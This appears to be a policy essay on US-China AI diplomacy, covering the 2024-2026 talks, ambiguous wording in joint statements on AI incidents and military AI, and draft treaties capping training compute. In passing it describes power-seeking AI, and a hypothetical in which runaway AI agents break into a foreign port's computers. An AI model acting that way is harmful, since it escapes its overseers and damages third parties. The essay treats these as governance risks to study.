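American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) connects the stall in Geneva to a mismatch between political and technical delegates.

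That November, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to both governments. The statement is clear that no AI system should order a launch by itself, but it doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Suppose an AI warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and advises the president to retaliate within ten minutes. If the president agrees, the country has still kept to the statement, because a human made the decision.

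Clearer wording was available in the 2022 review of nuclear policy in which the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed similar wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul. They added that this wording was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, so governments that want to abolish the weapons could support a rule about who launches them. China attended the conference but did not endorse the document.

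China accepted the shorter sentence two months later, which suggests that it would not have agreed to the omitted words. But it may have objected to something else in the Seoul document, or to the forum. A record of the Americans proposing the longer phrase in Lima and the Chinese striking it out would settle the question. Either way, the sentence is narrow but probably not constructively ambiguous, because the two governments seem to read it the same way.

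Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants to build on the sentence by including Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the United States and China would need to agree on red lines within those systems.

### An agreement to hold talks

Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not describe its scope.

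*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the US–China AI talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorists or criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the participants, place and agenda were undecided, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks.

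This vagueness seems to come from unfinished negotiations. Negotiators who deliberately hide a disagreement usually agree on careful wording, and here they agreed on little more than the word "dialogue". "Strategic stability", a phrase about the wider relationship from the same summit, is a better candidate for constructive ambiguity. Both governments endorsed it, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they define it differently. China put the phrase first in its list of results from the next summit, in September.

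### "Super intelligence" in Washington, AI in Beijing

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in New York the weekend before that summit. That is presumably why both governments later referred to a "next" exchange. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results.

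The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published an English version of the Chinese list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
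| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably worked from a shared draft and changed the noun. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He wants all American documents to use the new term. China's official text, published in Chinese by Xinhua, uses the ordinary word for AI throughout.

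Reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the difference the same day. A spokesperson replied that China "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese version, carried by the Hong Kong China News Agency, China respects the American *tifa* (提法), or way of putting something, which it can do without adopting the phrase. The spokesperson also said the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus", which implies that they did not have one yet.

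The difference over the noun was therefore almost certainly deliberate, and it let both governments avoid a quarrel. It works much like the separate statements of 1972, except that here neither side had to approve the other's document. The White House claims that Xi agreed to the term, but he may have made a polite remark that the Americans took as assent, or the White House may have exaggerated. The interpreters' notes would show what he said. In Sputnik's Chinese account of the leaders' talks on September 24, even Trump calls the technology AI, though a translator could have chosen that word.

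So far the two names probably refer to the same thing. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed humans, but Trump uses it for AI in general. If a later American administration returned to the specialists' meaning, it could argue that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident", and China could reply that its own text covers any AI. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, proposed talks about terminology in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Such talks might prevent this misunderstanding.

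The difference between "by November" and "in November" seems to be carelessness, since neither side had anything to gain from it. Sputnik's Chinese article translates the American phrase as "before November", which would rule out the month Beijing had named.

### A channel for undefined incidents

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which events would justify using the incident channel or what the two sides would tell each other. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the United States had proposed before the summit an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Neither government's announcement includes that threshold.

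Chinese scholars have suggested several uses for such a channel. Xiao worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would have it cover cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control over autonomous systems. In September the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon, so a stray military drone might fall under a different channel.

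A hypothetical case shows why the definition could matter. An American company loses control of some AI agents during a test, and they break into the computers of a Chinese port. The company finds out within an hour, but the port can tell only that the attack comes from America. If the channel is for national security threats, American officials may spend two days deciding whether this is one before they call. If it covers any loss of control that affects the other country, they have to call at once. China would have good reason to feel deceived if it had assumed the second rule and the Americans were following the first.

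Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline did not define an "emergency" either, though it specified the equipment and routed the main telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The missing definition did little harm because either leader could send a message whenever he liked and neither was obliged to. When the two governments added a duty in 1971 to report certain nuclear accidents immediately, they had to specify which accidents it covered. They chose unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

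The announcements of September 2026 do not specify whether the two governments may use the AI channel, as with the hotline, or must use it, as with the 1971 rule. The most likely explanation is that officials had not reached that question, since they agreed only "to establish" the channel. Both governments also have reason to keep any duty vague, because a precise one would require them to report embarrassing failures at their own companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

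Later talks should help distinguish these explanations. If officials soon produce a list of reportable incidents, the gap was temporary. If one side proposes a list and the other refuses it, they disagree about the duty. If neither proposes one for years, that would suggest each prefers to decide for itself when to call.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions that involve AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

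Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first statement requires human involvement in every military decision, but the second implies that AI may act alone in minor ones, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major.

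"Involved" is also weaker than the 2024 phrase "human control." If a commander launches a hundred drones and lets them choose their own targets for an hour, the commander was involved in the attack, but no human chose the targets. An American official could say that this satisfies a rule requiring human involvement, and a Chinese official could say that it breaks a rule requiring human control.

These words are weak evidence of strategy. Bessent is a finance minister who was summarizing a conversation on television, and the loose wording is probably his own. The two governments do not seem to have published a joint text, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither has explained how the understanding would work. Xi had told Trump in September that humans must keep control of AI, so the general idea would not have been new to him. But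 an understanding known mainly from one side's account has the same weakness as the remarks about the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands in the 1970s. If the two countries later disagree about an autonomous weapon, they will first have to argue about what their leaders said. A Chinese account of the conversation would help, especially if it also contained the word "major".

Both governments had said the dialogue would meet in November, but it is unclear whether it did. Prokerala's September report suggested that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the conversation Bessent described was the November round, and it produced an oral understanding on military AI. If the governments meant a separate meeting of officials, neither seems to have announced any results from it.

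### The rivalry that the statements leave out

A government can shelve a claim only if it has made one. The seven Antarctic claimants had drawn their sectors on maps, and Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets out how the treaty affects those claims. Neither the United States nor China claims a right to control AI in its statements on the technology, so a without-prejudice clause would have no claim to protect.

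The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, according to Berkowitz. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. They argue over advanced chips, export controls and access to each other's models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the trade board created in May appears to leave chips and AI aside. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks too, so that technical experts can make progress on shared risks such as cyberattacks.

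This is sensible advice for a first meeting, but leaving a subject off the agenda is different from shelving it. Neither government has agreed to leave a claim undecided or to limit what it does in the meantime. Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Udinmwen's article, and no promise made in 2026 prevented this.

A without-prejudice clause might still serve a narrower purpose. Cai warns that China would not accept being drawn into risk-assessment systems that the United States alone had defined. Neither government's September text states that taking part in the dialogue concedes nothing about export controls or technical standards, and a clause saying so would address some of that concern.

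### "Appropriate" in multilateral texts

Larger groups of countries have also relied on loose wording. In February 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it asks states to adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failures and make sure their personnel use "appropriate care".

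There is good evidence that the vagueness here is deliberate. American policy on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, and in 2018 the United States told a UN meeting that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A mine-clearing robot and a cruise missile probably do need different rules, but the word also lets each government judge its own conduct.

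The drafting history also shows a deliberate omission. The February version called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons, and the November version dropped that sentence. The United States kept the rule as its own policy, so it had not changed its mind. It may have wanted to attract more signatories or to confine the text to conventional forces. For the US–China statements, there is still no comparable evidence that drafters removed precise wording.

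In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

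"Where appropriate" is more likely an escape clause than constructive ambiguity, since a company and a government can both see that it lets a developer decline a test. Still, there could be a disagreement beneath the phrase about who decides when testing is appropriate. An earlier draft without the words would help to show this, especially with a record of who asked for them, and so would the first case in which a company refuses a test that one of the governments wants.

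## Could an ambiguous settlement contain a dispute over control of advanced AI?

The United States and China have negotiated nothing close to an agreement that would both limit the development of AI and shelve the question of who should control it. But several researchers have drafted or analyzed treaties to limit AI, and their work, together with the older cases, gives some idea of which provisions could be vague and which would have to be exact.

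### Is the stake indivisible?

Some writers treat superintelligence as a prize that only one country can win, because the first state to build it could overpower all the others and second place would be worth nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The leader might then find its rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defense, and the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. The paper also reports doubts. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and others expect spies to erase any lead. If the doubters are right, second place is worth a good deal.

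MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a bargain could make sense even if the winner could take everything. Before either has won, the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should want this, because a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of having it all.

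Fearon's bargaining model rests on a similar assumption about risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse note elsewhere that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis set people's relative risk aversion at 1.4, where 0 would mean indifference to risk. Someone with that level of risk aversion would value a 20 percent chance of everything and an 80 percent chance of 1 percent about as much as a guaranteed 1.6 percent, and so would prefer almost any promised share to the race.

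But that figure describes how people value money, not power. A country with 20 percent of the world's wealth can live well, but if it also has only 20 percent of the world's military power and a rival has the rest, it keeps its wealth only as long as the rival lets it. The benefits of AI therefore look easy to divide, while military supremacy does not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the bargain is available only until the winner is known, because a winner would have no reason to hand anything over. This condition matters more than the exact percentage, and it creates a commitment problem. In Powell's lottery, the loser can reject the result because it still has an army, whereas here the winner can renege because the loser can no longer resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such promises credible, though AI itself might help. If they are right, control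 of AI is largely divisible in principle, but the parties lack a way to enforce the division.

Politics could still make control of advanced AI indivisible in Goddard's sense. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who repeats this for years will find it hard to present a shared outcome without making it look like a defeat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could push it into one.

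### A race without a safe winner

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing. The first is losing the race. The second is war, because military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and might tempt some to automate nuclear decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war, or attack early for fear of falling behind. The third is that nobody wins, because the race leaves too little time to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043.

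If the third danger is real, both governments have a strong shared interest in slowing down, but each may still want to hurry. Suppose that control of AI is worth 100 to a government, and that a rival's victory and a loss of human control are both worth 0. If the government is careful, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, the rival has a 55 percent chance, and humans have a 5 percent chance of losing control. If it hurries, its own chance rises to 50 percent and the rival's falls to 30, but the chance of losing control rises to 20. Hurrying is worth 50 and care is worth 40, so the government hurries, even though this quadruples the risk that humans lose control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

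Now suppose both sides have credibly promised to give the loser 40 out of the 100. Care is worth 46 (40 percent of 60, plus 55 percent of 40) and hurrying is worth 42, so the government slows down. With these invented numbers, the promised share has to be nearly 30 to have this effect, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's 20 percent would not be enough. A sharing agreement could therefore make the race safer as well as fairer, but only if both sides believed the winner would keep its word.

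### An Article IV for AI

The following clause is invented, and adapts Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty to this dispute.

> 1. Joining this agreement does not mean that a party:
>
> (a) accepts that another party leads, or has a right to lead, in advanced AI;
>
> (b) gives up any position it has taken on who should build, own or govern such systems; or
>
> (c) changes its view of another party's standards, export controls or institutions.
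>
> 2. Nothing a party does while this agreement is in force creates, supports or weakens a right to govern advanced AI. No party may declare such a right during that time.

Neither government now claims such a right, so the clause would mostly protect their policies and standing. The United States, for example, could sit on a council with China as an equal without conceding that China had caught up. Paragraph 2 would also ease the worry that a temporary arrangement might become permanent by habit. That worry is reasonable because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the last significant agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

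The clause fails for training runs, in which thousands of chips turn data into a working AI model. A training run changes what a state can do, and no clause can cancel that change. Suppose that in the agreement's third year one party trains a system that can break into the other's military networks and design its own successor. Under paragraph 2, that party has gained no right to govern AI, but it no longer needs one. By contrast, when China opened Zhongshan station in the Australian sector of Antarctica, the station put only the strength of a legal claim at risk, and a treaty can cancel that effect.

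A state can also dismantle a station, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains why it may be impossible to prove that a trained model is gone. The weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, take up only about a terabyte for the largest open models, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A state could delete every copy and still be unable to convince its rival. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may also run on a few, which makes its use much harder to police than its training.

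An agreement with this clause and no limits on training would therefore put the parties in the earlier power-shift example, where one side attacks at the outset because it expects the other to grow much stronger. A freeze would have to limit training itself before it happens, which requires thresholds precise enough to check and someone able to check them. This is an inference from the older cases, but people drafting AI treaties have reached the same conclusion.

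### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft, and it proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that considers building superintelligence unacceptably dangerous before anyone knows how to control it.

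The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft includes a presumption that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption turns a vague purpose into a rule that inspectors can apply.

The limits are measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform during training. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would ban further training of an existing model if it used more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have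 to move to a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

Scher and colleagues prefer numbers to prevent disputes over how to interpret a phrase. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The trouble with the weapons passage of the Good Friday Agreement supports their view.

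However, the same amount of computation produces more capable AI every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, while Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold annual reduction. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² in about four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. At the faster rate, this would take little more than a year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

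This makes deadlock more dangerous than in Antarctica, where the freeze continues if governments cannot agree. Under the AI draft, the head of a technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially include only the United States and China and would decide by consensus. If they disagreed, the old limit would return and, unless the research restrictions worked perfectly, would allow slightly more capable AI each year.

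The same consensus rule weakens inspections. Observers can visit any Antarctic station without asking permission, but under the draft the council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site. As written, either founding member could block a visit to its own territory, though each would still have its satellites, spies and informants. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, sets the same training limits but has a council of 15 countries approve such inspections by majority vote. The United States or China could then lose a vote about its own military sites, which neither would readily accept. The two drafts suggest that the same limits can be set under different governing arrangements, but the arrangement affects whether anyone can enforce them.

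Existing models would remain in use and new ones would be barred, much as Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty preserved the seven existing claims and barred further claims. The country with the best models on the first day would keep them, so announcing the starting date in advance could lead countries to rush to finish training before it.

The draft would also have to shelve the question of Taiwan's status, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI similar to the one Taiwan has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement that includes the United States.

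The draft leaves open which other countries would join the council and exactly when the restrictions would end. It also leaves some necessary definitions to later annexes, including a precise definition of an AI chip. It authorizes sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes in response to violations, and the parties promise not to retaliate. Two nuclear powers could hardly rely on that promise. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless, though they think war more likely if the rival were visibly pulling far ahead.

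### How a freeze would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement based on such a computing limit might end. He reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none states specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end. He recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

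Under Finke's plan, the limits would apply from the first day, so the parties would postpone only the terms for relaxing them. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, by contrast, governments postponed the binding limits themselves. Finke's plan looks sound on this point by the standard of the older cases, since the conduct rules are exact and the parties postpone the hardest question.

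The five-year deadline is less promising, because deadlines were missed in Northern Ireland and under the Oslo and Minsk agreements. Missing this one could end the freeze, so a government that wanted to resume development could obstruct the talks and wait. Finke recognizes part of this danger, noting that companies confident that the freeze would expire could spend the remaining time preparing to speed up. The limits could instead continue until all parties agreed to relax them, as in Antarctica, but every party would then have a permanent veto over AI development, and fewer governments would sign.

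The two plans also differ on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. This guards against a member leaving in order to race. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a major AI data center, because members might need to respond quickly to an outsider that was catching up.

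Finke's organization would still have to define when the world is ready. He considers several tests, including approval by an expert panel, mathematical proofs of safety and a period without serious incidents. He finds that the tests that best capture the real danger are generally harder to verify. Negotiators could avoid the problem with a phrase such as "adequate preparedness", but they would then argue over whether anyone had met the condition, as Russia and Ukraine did over Minsk II.

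### How long the option lasts

Eleven years passed between Julio Escudero's suggestion of a moratorium and the signing of the Antarctic Treaty, with little harm to the claimants. A similar delay over AI could make an agreement impossible to enforce. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient way of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that can spread and survive without human help.

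He also writes that verification would first require governments to find the chips, which is feasible while most computing power sits in fairly few large data centers and a handful of factories make the best chips. Governments would then need to tell whether a monitored chip was training a new model or only running an old one. Researchers have early versions of tools for this, but the tools must withstand tampering by a state. If these methods failed, each country could switch its chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm it, though both would lose the use of existing AI.

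Military sites are the hardest part. If a government keeps inspectors out of a military data center, its rival has to allow for a secret program whether or not one exists. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI.

Barnett does not specify where the limits should be. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is built, so governments may not notice a point of no return until they have passed it. He recommends starting early with measures that do not stop development, such as fitting new chips with devices that report their location. The United States and China could take many of these steps without agreeing on anything else.

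These proposals do not independently confirm one another. Barnett helped produce the 2025 draft and uses it as his model, and Finke assumes a similar limit on computation. If such limits proved unsuitable, all three proposals would need rethinking.

### What the text could leave vague

In the older cases, vagueness did the most harm when one side could gain power by acting on its own interpretation of the text. By that test, negotiators could leave open several large questions about AI. The wordings in this table are invented.

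| Open question | Wording both might sign | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finally governs advanced AI | "an appropriate international framework" | The leading AI powers | All UN members |
| Whose values prevail | "for the benefit of humanity" | Individual freedom comes first | Development and social order come first |
| How to share the benefits | "fair access" | Any country may buy the services | Every country receives a share |
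| Whether the pause is permanent | "until the parties agree that it is safe to proceed" | A pause that will end | A ban that any party can keep in place |

Values may be the easiest question to leave unresolved, because the parties can agree on dangers without agreeing on ideals. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, and the United States has since revoked an executive order that was central to the American side, so the overlap may be smaller now.

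A text without an end date could win support from people who disagree about whether limits on AI should be permanent. Some writers think that states should never build certain kinds of AI, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades and then end.

Vagueness about benefits is riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain is possible only while nobody knows who will win. A working freeze preserves that uncertainty, so the parties could settle the details later. But if the freeze ended before they did, the race would resume with nothing promised to the loser.

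The provisions that limit or reveal power would have to be exact. The text would have to specify how large a training run may be and how to count its operations, which chips each party must declare, which research it must stop, where inspectors may go without the host's consent, and what happens when a deadline passes. Terms such as "appropriate safeguards" would leave each government to judge its own training runs.

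### Speed, companies and secret work

Diplomacy moves more slowly than AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligent help would not necessarily shorten this much. Once an agreement existed, it could work faster. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and inspectors would gain access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. These deadlines would speed up enforcement but not negotiation, which is a good reason to prepare texts early.

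A second difficulty is that private companies build most of the leading models, and companies don't sign treaties between states. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law to make its chemical firms comply. Scher and colleagues would likewise make each state responsible for all training within its borders. They estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes oversight more practical. But Barnett warns that these companies are rich and will probably lobby against any halt. A promise by governments to "use their influence" on companies would repeat the mistake made over IRA weapons, since a government could keep that promise while its companies continued training.

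Secret progress is a harder problem. A large hidden data center uses a lot of electricity and employs people who might talk, and the draft offers informants protection and asylum. A few researchers with ordinary computers are much less visible, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a group could escape notice. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments agree. If so, a freeze could only delay superintelligence. The delay might be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems, but the arrangement would be unlikely to last as long as the Antarctic Treaty.

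An agreement might also give false reassurance. Both sides rearmed during the Minsk years, and a vague AI treaty could similarly let leaders announce success while their laboratories carried on. Precise limits and inspections would reduce this risk, but governments are least willing to accept them. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes that each country improve safety for its own reasons while the two share methods for testing dangerous abilities. They would not need to trust each other's promises, because experts can often tell from a conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

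This more modest approach has a clear advantage in that nobody could mistake it for a freeze. It also needs no shelving clause, since neither side gives anything up. Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough. American and Chinese officials could learn from such talks that their counterparts understood a danger, but not whether the other side was secretly training a larger model.
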